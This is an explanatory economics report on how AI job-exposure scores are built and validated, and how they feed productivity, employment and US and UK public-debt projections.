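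Yin and Ogut then tried to remove the effect of the user mix. If an occupation supplies 10% of a platform's conversations but only 2% of jobs, they divide its score by five. The adjustment reduced the estimated employment effect by 42% for Copilot and by 93% for observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory's hybrid score. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers also replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries among the jobs ranked most exposed.

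The correction may go too far. Programmers may use Claude heavily because it is especially useful to them. If so, dividing by their share of conversations removes real exposure along with the bias. For a score that consists only of conversation shares, the correction leaves only the size of each occupation, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge. They treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range. The true effect lies within that range only if the tasks users bring to the platform are skewed in the same direction as the occupations, and no current data can fully test whether they are.

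### The match with official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with the job growth that BLS projected for each occupation from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. An occupation with 75% exposure, the figure for computer programmers, would have projected growth 4.5 points lower over the decade than one with none. They say this relationship provides "some validation" of their score, but call it "slight". The theoretical ratings by Eloundou and colleagues showed no such relationship on their own.

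Agreement with BLS projections corroborates an exposure score but doesn't externally validate it, because BLS analysts could share the researchers' mistakes. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves note that the government's past occupational projections added little to extending existing trends. We also can't conclude much about the theoretical score from its lack of correlation with the projections. BLS builds the historical pace of technological change into them, so even a perfect measure of what AI can do might not match.

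The relationship also depends on whose usage data goes into the score. Yin and Ogut repeated the comparison with the same BLS projections and employment weights. The table shows how much higher or lower projected ten-year growth was for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Exposure measure | Difference in projected growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.70 |
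| Observed exposure, corrected for user mix | −0.38 |
| Microsoft Copilot usage | −1.50 |
| ChatGPT usage | +1.74 |
| Workers' own reports of using AI at work | +1.67 |

The last three measures aren't direct substitutes for observed exposure, since they don't combine usage with ratings of what AI can do in each task. Even so, a researcher who started with ChatGPT data or a worker survey would have found that BLS expects faster growth in jobs where workers use AI more.

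### Averaging, updating and ranking

Some researchers respond to unstable scores by averaging ratings from several raters. Henseke and colleagues had nine AI models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 occupation groups. They then measured how consistently the ratings ranked the resulting 1,100 combinations, using a reliability score where 1 means perfect consistency.

| What differed between ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
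|---|---|
| Random seed only, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed only, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Switching between versions of Google's models changed the ordering about as much as switching companies did. Across all nine models, a single rating had a reliability of about 0.75. If raters' errors are independent, averaging k of them raises a reliability of r to

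kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

For nine raters, that gives 6.75 ÷ 7, or 0.96, which matches what Henseke and colleagues found. But averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share. The models learned from much of the same text, including published claims about which jobs AI will affect. If all nine repeated the same mistake, their scores would still look highly reliable.

Combining exposure scores seems to improve prediction, but the result is harder to interpret. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Frank, Ahn and Moro found that exposure scores from the previous decade were weakly correlated with one another, sometimes negatively. A weighted combination of five scores explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, much more than any single score. Lund and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not rely on one score. However, one of the five,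 Frey and Osborne's probabilities, describes an earlier technology and correlates at −0.58 with the British index of exposure to generative AI, so an average of those two doesn't measure exposure to either technology.

Repeating the 2023 ratings with newer models may not track progress in AI. Average exposure scores for British jobs fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then 0.29 across successive versions of Google's Gemini, while AI became far more capable. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* proposes giving the rating model recent news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed more than 20% of labels without this evidence and under 1.6% with it.

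The new ratings also correlated 3.5% to 9.2% more closely with observed exposure, depending on the model. This is limited support, because observed exposure reflects one company's users and how quickly they adopt AI, so a good measure of capability could differ from it considerably. Another approach is to test AI on the work itself. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues also review, gives AI agents real remote-work projects. In 2025 the best agents completed 2.5% of them acceptably, but this figure also needs regular updating.

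Exposure scores may rank jobs similarly even when they disagree about how exposed those jobs are. The nine raters' rankings, for example, correlated at between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above one half ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The 13% that the same team reported earlier falls within that range. Raising the required time saving from 25% to 50% cut the share of jobs above one half from 29% to 4% but barely changed the ranking.

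Yin and her co-authors found the opposite. Yin says their models' rankings "barely correlate". The rubric may explain part of the difference. Yin and her co-authors asked for a single label for each task, whereas Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities across several exposure levels and described the occupation in detail. When Henseke and colleagues tried the single-label rubric, the same model's ratings under the two rubrics agreed at only 0.57, less than any two of their nine models agreed with each other. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which uses a different rubric to rate whether AI could learn tasks through trial and error, found correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 between its main model and two others. The models' average scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Models therefore do not always disagree as much as Yin and her co-authors found.

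Two rankings can be highly correlated and still place many occupations differently. Yin and Ogut found that occupation rankings from the first and fifth releases of Claude usage data correlated at 0.85, yet 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. A government that offered retraining to workers in the top quarter of occupations would choose a noticeably different group depending on the release it used.

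Stable rankings don't guarantee stable conclusions either. Henseke and colleagues compared exposure ranks with British job adverts. Once they allowed for how easily people can do each job from home, the relationship after 2022 was positive and significant for seven raters and small and negative for two. Exposure and suitability for remote work correlate at 0.82 across British occupations, so the analysis relied on the small part of the ranking that remote work doesn't explain. The raters disagreed most about that part.

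The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that anyone who uses a language model's ratings in further analysis needs a small validation sample, a set of cases with known correct answers. Researchers can then estimate the model's errors and correct for them. For exposure scores, they could time workers on a random sample of O*NET tasks with and without AI, which would also reveal errors that every rater shares.

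## How do models get from AI to growth and employment in the whole economy?

Many estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy start with an exposure score and multiply it by a few other numbers. The result is usually a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that more labour or capital doesn't explain. If the exposure score is twice as high as it should be, the projected gain is too.

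### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

The multiplication rests on a theorem that the US economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the percentage cost saving times that activity's share of GDP. If drafting contracts accounts for 2% of GDP and AI cuts the cost by 30%, TFP rises by about 0.6%. The modeller doesn't have to trace how contracts affect every other industry, because market prices already reflect how much people value the activity. The theorem is exact only for very small changes.

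For AI, the formula becomes

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated both terms for the next ten years. He took from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings that tasks worth about 20% of GDP are exposed, and assumed that AI will be profitable in 23% of them. That leaves 4.6% of GDP. With an average cost saving of about 14%, the gain is

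0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then argues that even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

### How other inputs give ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with inputs from their own reading of the research and got 0.68 percentage points a year. They split the cost saving into two factors, the saving on labour and labour's share of costs. With Acemoglu's inputs, their version gives 0.70% over ten years, slightly above his 0.66%. The table starts from that 0.70% and changes one input at a time.

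| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All inputs together | | | 6.8% |

Changing the exposure input triples the result, changing the profitability input doubles it, and changing the labour saving raises it by half. These effects multiply, so together they change the result far more than any one alone.

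Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks, while the 60% exposure figure comes from a study that scored the abilities each job requires. Treating an ability score as a share of tasks requires an assumption, and Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that the share of exposed tasks is close to the share of GDP those tasks produce. Even task ratings can vary widely, and Yin and her co-authors got 14% and 51% from different AI models. If those figures also held for GDP, Acemoglu's other inputs would turn them into gains of 0.5% and 1.8%.

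The profitability input is the least well measured. The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of the time, US firms would have found it worth adopting for that share of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper, and that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated that if costs fell 50% a year, the profitable share would reach about 80% within ten years. Aghion and Bunel used a profitable share of 50% in their central case because one estimate put the recent fall in computing costs at 22% a year.

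That 22% covers only hardware. The cost of using AI can fall faster because developers also find ways to do the same task with less computing. But the formula has no separate term for obstacles other than price, such as difficulty getting access to a firm's records.

Researchers have measured the labour saving directly, but only for a few kinds of work. One study found that customer-service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after a few months. Others found gains of 40% in professional writing and 56% in programming. Acemoglu averaged the 14% and the 40%, leaving out the programming study because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel averaged all three, using 25% for customer service. Both calculations apply the average to every task in which AI is profitable, including many that no one has tested. They also treat a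 productivity gain as an equal cost saving, which overstates the saving a little, since a 25% rise in output per hour cuts the hours needed by only 20%.

Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by multiplying all the lowest values they considered plausible, and then all the highest. They call 0.68 their median estimate, though it is the product of one chosen set of inputs and not the middle of a distribution. The range is useful as a sensitivity analysis because it shows that researchers working from the published literature can defend results that differ by a factor of more than 15.

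Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without using exposure, by supposing that it will raise growth about as much as an earlier technology did. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2007. This method assumes that AI is one of the technologies that raise productivity most. The timing is also uncertain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI's gains within a few years because they count those thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put the gains in the 2050s.

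### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Both sets of inputs describe what AI will be doing in the mid-2030s, so current data can only show whether the economy is on its way there. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists mostly completed in June 2026, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The economists judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and attributed the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

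That pickup is large in output per hour but absent in total factor productivity (TFP). Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. TFP grew by 0.07% over the same period, after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted it for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment.

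The match with Acemoglu's 0.07 points is a coincidence. His figure is AI's contribution alone, while the San Francisco figure is the net effect of everything that changed productivity that year. AI could have added half a point while other factors subtracted a similar amount. TFP data for a single year are also noisy and often revised.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said in an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019 (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it amounts to about 0.14 points a year, twice Acemoglu's average and a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's.

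Furman expects the contribution to grow. He says most firms have yet to use AI at scale, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet seen results. Perhaps 10% have already made large gains. He forecasts that growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley expect. The economist Ilian Mihov, whom 冯 also interviewed, sees no AI effect in the figures for 2024 and 2025 and calculates that TFP fell in 2026.

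### From productivity to jobs

Hulten's formula doesn't estimate employment, but its inputs imply how much labour AI would free. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects tasks making up 4.6% of the economy and reduces the labour they need by 27%. If those tasks employ a similar share of workers, AI would free about 1.2% of all working hours over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 12%, a larger share than the 9% of workers Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace.

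Whether GDP rises depends on what happens to the hours AI saves. If all the displaced workers move to equally productive jobs, GDP grows by the full amount of the TFP gain. If none of them find work, the economy produces the same output with fewer people. TFP rises in both cases, so a projection of faster productivity growth is compatible with either full employment or heavy job losses.

Most growth models assume that the labour force determines employment in the long run, with wages adjusting until everyone who wants a job has one. Korinek and colleagues assume that workers move slowly between occupations, which is why their extreme scenario has both much higher GDP and unemployment of nearly 12%.

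### What the formula leaves out

**Investment.** TFP growth makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it and output rises further. In a standard growth model, the eventual rise in output per worker is about the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 57%, Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66% raises output per worker by about 1.2%, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% raises it by about 12%. Firms take time to add equipment, so much of the rise could come after the ten-year window.

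Investment in AI infrastructure raises GDP during construction, whether or not anyone's work becomes more productive. By February 2026, large technology companies had committed around $650 billion to this infrastructure for the year. Furman says AI still affects the US economy mainly through this extra demand, so fast GDP growth during the building boom is weak evidence for any of the TFP estimates.

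**New tasks.** A product that doesn't exist yet has no share of GDP, so the formula multiplies its benefits by zero. Acemoglu does discuss new tasks and warns that some, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could raise GDP while making society worse off.

When AI makes production cheaper, it raises the level of output once, and growth returns to its old rate after every firm has adopted it. Faster research could raise the growth rate itself. Suppose cheaper production adds 0.68 percentage points a year to growth for ten years and then nothing, while faster research adds 0.3 points a year indefinitely. After ten years, research has added less than half as much to output as cheaper production has, and it overtakes cheaper production after about 23 years.

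*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the channels that matter most. It suggests that productivity growth could double if more fields of science came to rely on large-scale computing. Aghion and Bunel agree that their own estimate may be a lower bound for this reason, but say the size of the effect is very hard to estimate. For example, AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. They add that their estimate could also be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep innovative rivals out.

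**Falling costs after adoption.** A firm usually automates a task at about the point when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. If both cost $30, the firm saves nothing at first. If the machine's cost then falls by 20% a year, the task costs less than $10 five years later, whereas a worker's wage would probably have risen. An average saving of 27% or 40%, taken from experiments with one generation of tools, therefore includes only the first part of the gain from moving a task to a technology that improves quickly.

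### Bottlenecks and near-full automation

Hulten's formula becomes a poor approximation when AI takes over a large part of the economy. For example, if an economy has 100 workers and AI learns to do the tasks of 30 of them at no cost, output can't grow unless people do more of the other 70 workers' tasks. Once all 100 workers share those tasks, output rises by 43% (100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.43), while the formula gives 30%. The gap widens as AI takes over more of the work.

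| Share of work AI does at no cost | Rise in output according to the formula | Rise in output if the remaining tasks limit it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 900% |
| 99% | 99% | 9,900% |

Raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 90% to 99% matters far more than raising it from zero to 50%, because the tasks that only people can do limit total output. A model's projection for very capable AI therefore depends mostly on an assumption about the last few tasks, such as physical work or decisions that the law requires a human to make. Exposure scores are least helpful here, since they are designed to find the tasks that AI could do first.

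Wages in this example rise with output because human work is the scarce input. If AI could do every task, the supply of workers would no longer limit output, and employers would have no reason to pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Growth would depend on how fast machines could build more machines, and on energy and raw materials. Investment, which adds a modest amount to Acemoglu's estimate, would drive almost all of the growth.

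Two economists can therefore agree on what AI does to each task today and still project very different futures. An economist who expects the affected share to stay near 5% can safely use the formula, but one who expects it to approach 100% needs a different model. No advanced economy has been through a similar change that could be used to test that model.

### The Congressional Budget Office's 0.1 points

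CBO has to choose a single number for its baseline. It assumes AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points from 2026 to 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and the Reuters reporters Lawder and Cowan. By 2036, output would be 1% higher than it would have been without AI, as Bove (2026) reported in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*.

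*CBO's Economic Forecast*, a presentation by CBO economist Betz (2025), explains where such an adjustment fits. CBO starts its projection of long-run TFP growth from a weighted average of the past 25 years. Analysts then adjust for anything that departs significantly from that period. When immigration surged, for example, they lowered the projection because new workers were younger and less educated on average, and raised it because more scientists and engineers would produce more innovation. CBO feeds the resulting TFP into a growth model together with the labour force and the capital stock.

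With this method, the AI adjustment should cover only gains beyond those already in the average. The past 25 years include much of the internet boom and two decades of steadily improving software. As the years after 2022 enter the average, it will include some of AI's actual effect, and CBO will have to reduce the separate adjustment to avoid counting that effect twice.

CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and it lists growth from AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast. Its estimate of 0.1 points is close to Acemoglu's and about a seventh of Aghion and Bunel's. In its February projections, CBO (2026) treats faster productivity growth from generative AI as one of several factors that offset one another, with slow labour force growth working in the opposite direction. It projects that unemployment will fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2032, with no lasting rise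 as AI spreads.

CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year through 2036, and the Trump administration expects 3.0%. If AI alone had to make up the difference, it would need to add 1.3 points a year, including the 0.1 already in CBO's baseline. That is slightly more than the top of Aghion and Bunel's range. Extra investment would supply some of that growth, so the required TFP gain would be smaller, but still well above their central estimate.

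### What happened to the NAFTA models

No one can yet compare these ten-year projections with the outcome. The best-known test of a related kind of model concerns trade. Before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, economists projected its effects with applied general-equilibrium models, which represent many industries at once and let prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. In 2005, the economist Timothy Kehoe compared the projections of three prominent models with the actual changes in trade between Canada, Mexico and the United States.

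The models greatly underestimated the growth in trade and did poorly at predicting which industries would see the largest changes. Kehoe traced much of the problem to products that the countries had barely traded before. The models scaled up existing trade, so they predicted almost no trade in these products, but trade in many of them grew quickly. He also concluded that the models could not explain changes in the wider economy without accounting for changes in productivity.

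The collapse of Mexico's currency in December 1994 probably explains some of the gap. It made Mexican exports much cheaper, and none of the modellers had set out to predict it. But it doesn't explain why the models ranked industries so badly.

Kehoe, Jack Rossbach and Kim Ruhl applied this diagnosis in 2015. They used the share of barely traded products in each industry to predict where trade would grow, and did better than the older models. A 2017 review by Kehoe, Pau Pujolàs and Rossbach found that general-equilibrium models still had trouble predicting how past trade reforms affected individual industries, and recommended adding more detailed product data.

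New tasks pose a similar problem for models of AI, since neither O*NET nor Hulten's formula accounts for work that doesn't exist yet. If the comparison holds, estimates based on them are likely to miss some of the growth and to be less reliable for particular occupations than for the total.

But the NAFTA result doesn't mean that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. The trade models started from tariff cuts set by treaty and mispredicted how people would respond. Economists modeling AI also have to guess the size of the initial change, and if firms adopt AI slowly, even a small projected gain could prove too large.

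## How are the effects on taxes, spending and public debt projected?

The last link in the chain turns a projection of growth into a projection of public debt. Budget analysts measure debt relative to GDP, because GDP is roughly what a government can tax. Each year's ratio follows from the previous one:

d = d₋₁ × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) + p,

where d is debt as a share of GDP, d₋₁ is the same share a year earlier, r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is GDP growth, and p is the primary deficit (spending other than interest, minus revenue) as a share of GDP.

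Suppose debt equals 100% of GDP, interest and growth are both 4%, and the primary deficit is 2% of GDP. Debt then rises to 102% of GDP. If growth is 4.5% and nothing else changes, debt rises to only 101.5%. If the interest rate is also 4.5%, debt still rises to 102%. AI can affect growth, the interest rate and the primary deficit, and the primary deficit takes the most assumptions to model.

### What faster growth does to the budget

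Dynan and colleagues work through the whole calculation for the United States, starting from CBO's baseline, in which federal debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056. They add AI effects beyond the 0.1 percentage points a year that CBO already assumes for the coming decade. In their first scenario, TFP growth in the business sector rises from 1.1% to 1.6% a year, and everyone's income rises in proportion. The business sector produces about three-quarters of GDP, so this directly raises annual GDP growth by 0.38 points. Extra investment raises growth further, and GDP is 5% higher than in the baseline after ten years and 16% higher after thirty.

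The projections of the budget's response rely mainly on CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025), which varied the agency's economic assumptions one at a time.

Tax receipts grow slightly faster than GDP because income tax thresholds rise with prices or not at all, so real pay rises push people into higher brackets. After thirty years this adds only 0.14% of GDP to annual revenue.

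Social Security, the US state pension, links a new retiree's benefit to wages, then raises it each year with prices. Suppose two people are each entitled to $24,000 a year at today's wages, and one retires now and the other in ten years. If real wages grow by 1% a year, the second person's pension starts at about $26,500 in today's money. If they grow by 1.5%, it starts at about $27,900. The first person gets $24,000 in today's money either way. Faster growth therefore raises pension spending, but by less than it raises GDP.

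**Health.** CBO assumes that, over the long run, Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, costs more per person as GDP per person rises. But its faster-growth scenarios leave Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, so it shrinks relative to GDP. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, shrinks slightly more because growth makes some families ineligible.

**Discretionary spending** is the money Congress votes on each year for defence, research, transport and other programmes. CBO's scenarios assume that faster growth doesn't change it. Dynan and colleagues found that hard to believe over thirty years, so they let it rise with inflation for ten years and then, after a five-year transition, with GDP. Under their method, it still falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056, compared with 4.0% under CBO's.

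Faster growth tends to raise interest rates. CBO expects them to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. The government pays the higher rates on new borrowing and on existing debt when it refinances.

Together, these changes lower debt after thirty years by 39 percentage points, to 136% of GDP instead of 175%. About 30 of those points come from noninterest spending falling relative to GDP, 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from revenue. AI's gains are taxed, but the revenue contribution is small because it counts only revenue growth beyond GDP growth.

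### How much of the gain is a policy assumption

Most of the improvement therefore requires Congress to let pensions grow more slowly than wages, and public services more slowly than private spending, for three decades. If Congress instead kept noninterest spending at its baseline share of GDP, the same growth would lower debt by only about 9 percentage points, to roughly 166% of GDP.

Historical data give some support to the smaller figure. Dynan and colleagues report that federal revenue, nondefence discretionary spending, and benefits other than Social Security and the main health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for sixty years, and that defence spending has shown none for thirty. They say the projected improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

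Total spending has not shrunk either. Noninterest spending averaged 18.3% of GDP from 1970 to 2019 and was 19.9% in 2025, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). This is weaker evidence, because an ageing population and rising health costs would have pushed spending up whatever happened to productivity.

The interest-rate assumption has a smaller but still large effect. If rates didn't respond to faster growth, debt would be up to a further 12 points lower, or 51 points below the baseline. Dynan and colleagues think AI might hold rates down by attracting foreign savings, or push them up through a long boom in building data centres and power stations.

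### What happens when workers lose their jobs

The other three scenarios change who receives the extra income and how many people work. The table compares them with the first.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth (points a year) | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 |
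| Rising inequality | 0.5 | None | Richest fifth | 49 |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 | 2% | Richest fifth | 49 |
| Permanent displacement | 1.0 | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 |

Rising inequality improves the budget because richer households pay higher average tax rates. Dynan and colleagues apply to the extra income a tax rate of 25.9%, the average federal rate for the richest fifth of households, instead of 20.6%, the average for all households. They also assume that Medicaid savings are a third smaller, since poorer families' incomes don't rise. The extra tax revenue exceeds the lost Medicaid savings.

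The job-loss scenario has the same 49-point result because it was not estimated separately. It assumes that people who keep their jobs make up the lost work, so GDP doesn't change, and it leaves out the extra benefits that displaced workers would claim. The figure therefore doesn't measure what displacement costs the government. If the lost work did reduce GDP, debt would fall by less, but no estimate is given of how much less.

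In the permanent displacement scenario, extra capital replaces the lost labour, and GDP is 35% higher after thirty years. Growth is twice as strong as in the scenario with rising inequality, yet debt falls by the same amount, because the government taxes capital income more lightly. Dynan and colleagues built their tax rate on capital in steps:

- Investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a rate of about 10%, a rough average of CBO's figures for equipment (6%) and buildings (21%).
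- Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28%. This combines the 21% corporate tax with an effective capital gains rate of 9%, which allows for owners who delay selling or leave assets to their heirs.
- If AI's income splits evenly between the two, the average rate is 19%.
- They then cut the rate to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

If capital and labour in the richest fifth shared the income, and the government taxed all of it at 25.9%, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49 and end up lower than it is today. The 45-point difference comes entirely from the tax rate, so each extra percentage point of tax lowers debt by about 4 points. On that basis, debt would fall by about 65 points without the evasion adjustment. Dynan and colleagues give no evidence for the size of that adjustment.

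They also ignore the tax lost when displaced workers' wages turn into profits, which they expect to be small. A rough calculation supports this. If 6% of workers lose jobs with average pay and labour's share of GDP is 57%, about 3.4% of GDP moves from wages to profits. Taxing that income at 15% instead of 20.6% costs about 0.2% of GDP a year by the end of the period. Because the losses build up gradually, they would add only about 3 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio.

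### Will AI erode the tax base?

Headline tax rates are a poor measure of how lightly the United States taxes capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) contrasts the top income tax rate on wages, 37%, with a 21% corporate rate and a top rate of 23.8% on long-term capital gains. But a company's profits can be taxed at both of the lower rates in turn, for a combined rate of about 40%. Capital is taxed less in practice because investors can postpone gains, hold shares in retirement accounts or give them to charitable endowments, and because the tax code favours investment in equipment. The argument that AI will erode the tax base therefore depends on effective rates, which are harder to measure.

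The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, modelled an extreme scenario in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). Wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76, while GDP stays on its baseline path. The average effective tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits reduces tax revenue by 20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8% of GDP a year. The OBR's model gives a loss of nearly 4%. The OBR describes the scenario as highly stylised and notes that labour's share of UK income has stayed close to 55% since the mid-1980s, through the spread of computers and the internet.

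The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, considers the worry that AI will erode the tax base overstated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that displaced workers will find other jobs, so labour's share is unlikely to fall far or for long. In its view, the tax base would erode only after a steep fall that lasted many years.

The OBR's scenario is a fall of that kind, and the OBR places it at the upper end of those in the research literature. At the same tax rates, a fall a quarter as large would still cost about 1% of GDP a year. Revenue can rise every year and still shrink relative to GDP if the economy grows faster. This is mainly a problem if public-sector pay, pensions and health costs keep up with GDP.

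### How other estimates compare

CBO publishes rules of thumb for how its projections respond to small changes in productivity growth, the labour force, interest rates and inflation. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) gives four unfavourable scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027–2036, compared with a total projected deficit of $24.4 trillion. In the 2024 edition, the scenarios made each variable 0.1 percentage points worse than in the baseline. CBO (2024) described the effects as roughly symmetrical, so slightly faster productivity growth should reduce deficits by about as much as slower growth raises them.

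The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that generative AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and reduce deficits by about $400 billion over ten years, or about $270 billion for each 1% of GDP. CBO's 0.1 points a year adds up to about 1% of GDP by 2036, so the two groups agree fairly closely on how much a given amount of growth reduces deficits. Their baselines are also similar. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* projects average growth of 1.8% a year for 2027–2036, the same as CBO. This agreement corroborates the estimates but doesn't prove them, since both groups apply the same tax code and current-law spending rules. If Congress departs from current law, both will be wrong in the same direction.

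The Budget Lab at Yale projected only the effect on revenue. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. Axios reports that this scenario has GDP growing 3.3% a year while labour's share of income falls, and that slow AI growth would barely change revenue. CBO's projected deficit for 2030 is $2.2 trillion, about ten times the $216 billion gain. This comparison slightly understates the potential effect of faster growth, which would have had only a few years to compound by 2030.

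The OBR's long-term projections show most clearly how much the effect of productivity growth on debt depends on spending assumptions. In its baseline, UK government debt rises from 95% of GDP in 2030–31 to about 300% in 2075–76. In the higher-productivity scenario, TFP grows by 1.3% a year instead of 1%, and debt reaches about 180%. The OBR assumes that public-sector pay, pensions and other welfare payments rise with earnings, that public investment rises with GDP, and that all other spending stays the same in real terms. When it instead holds total noninterest spending at the baseline share of GDP, almost all of the 120-point reduction in debt disappears.

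The OBR's 120 points and the 39 points of Dynan and colleagues are not directly comparable, because the British projection runs twenty years longer and assumes that interest rates don't respond to growth. But in both models, most of the improvement comes from the government letting part of its spending grow more slowly than the economy.

### Can AI growth fix the deficit?

The optimists' best argument is that a government can control its debt without balancing its budget. If debt equals GDP and GDP grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, debt falls as a share of GDP whenever the total deficit, including interest, is below about 4% of GDP. The productivity boom that Harris and colleagues model would cut the US deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%, well below that threshold. Axios reports that debt would level off as a share of GDP under the Budget Lab at Yale's most optimistic scenario,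 which assumes strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

AI could also save the government money directly. Industry leaders say it will make public services cheaper to run and slow the growth of Medicare and Medicaid spending. Riedl (2026) disputes these claims in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*. Dynan and colleagues don't model such savings, so their scenarios would be too pessimistic if the savings turned out to be large.

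Sceptics reply that the gain is too small and that AI would also offset part of it. Harris and colleagues find five ways this could happen: longer lives would mean more years of pensions and health care, displaced workers would claim more support, lightly taxed capital would receive more of the income, and higher interest rates and an AI arms race would add to spending. Supporting displaced workers could be the most expensive item, depending on what Congress decides. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. The Budget Lab at Yale similarly warns that policymakers should count the cost of supporting displaced workers when they discuss AI's productivity gains (Fortune, 2026). In the lab's scenarios with major job losses and government help for those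 workers, the budget still improves, but by less.

In principle, faster growth could widen the deficit if it raised interest and health costs by more than it raised tax revenue. The figures from Dynan and colleagues make this hard to believe for steady growth. After thirty years GDP is 16% higher, which at an average tax rate of 20.6% brings in extra revenue worth about 3.3% of baseline GDP. An interest rate half a percentage point higher on debt of 136% of GDP costs about 0.8% of baseline GDP. For the deficit to widen, extra health spending would have to exceed the remaining 2.5%.

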